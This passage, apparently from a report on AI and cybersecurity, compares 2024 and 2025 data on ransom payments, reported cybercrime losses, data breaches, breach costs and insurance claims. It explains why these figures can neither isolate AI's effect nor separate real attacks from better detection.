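Harm to victims is a better measure than flaws, but it takes longer to appear. Full-year totals for 2026, when most of the strongest hacking models came out, won't be available until 2027. Four sources cover 2025. Chainalysis traces cryptocurrency payments to ransomware gangs, and the FBI adds up the losses that victims report. The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American nonprofit, counts publicly reported data breaches. IBM surveys about 600 breached organisations a year.

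| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ransom payments (Chainalysis) | $892 million | $820 million |
| Reported cybercrime losses (FBI) | $16.6 billion | About $21 billion |
| US data breaches (Identity Theft Resource Center) | 3,152 | 3,322 |
| Average cost of a breach (IBM's annual report) | $4.88 million | $4.44 million |

These figures support different conclusions because they measure different things. Much of the FBI's total is fraud, including $6.6 billion from investment scams in 2024. AI may well help scammers, but the amount they steal is a poor measure of attacks on software. IBM's 2025 figure covers breaches from March 2024 to February 2025, before most of the AI attacks described here.

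Ransom payments fell even though the number of victims claimed by gangs rose by about half in 2025, according to Chainalysis. Gangs exaggerate, but a smaller share of victims is also paying. Coveware, which negotiates with the gangs for victims, reports that 23% paid in the third quarter of 2025, a record low. In Slayton's terms, the benefit of attacking fell. Victims who refuse to pay still have to rebuild their systems, though, so their losses may not have fallen.

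An advantage of insurance claims is that insurers know how many customers they have, so they can calculate how often customers claim. Allianz reported that the total cost of its cyber claims fell by more than 50% in the first half of 2025, and that claims above €1 million became about 30% less common. But companies that buy insurance from Allianz are often large and fairly well protected. A single attack can also outweigh a fall in claims over six months. In August 2025 hackers stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates such events, estimated the damage to the UK economy at £1.9 billion.

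None of these totals isolates the effect of AI. Ransom payments, for example, can fall because companies keep better backups or because the police break up a gang. For 2024 and 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists rises of 23% in attempts to steal credentials and 87% in ransomware and other destructive attacks. It describes AI's contribution to the growth in data and credential theft as limited and probably secondary to other causes.

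Better detection can even make reported break-ins rise while real ones fall. Suppose attackers break into 1,000 companies one year, and 40% of the victims notice and report it, which makes 400 reports. The next year attackers break into only 900, but half of the victims notice and report it, which makes 450. Reported break-ins have risen by 12.5%, although real ones have fallen by 10%.

Mosk's data contain a real example of uneven detection. The first evidence of an attack on a Chinese firm's product typically appears 175 days after the flaw is published, compared with the day of publication for the 13 organisations. Over a longer period, attackers exploit a similar share of flaws in Chinese products as in most other companies' products, but a count of only the first month would suggest they had little interest in Chinese ones. Changes in the law can also affect the number of known cases.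 Since September 2026 the EU has required makers to report exploited flaws, so that number will probably rise even if attackers do nothing new.
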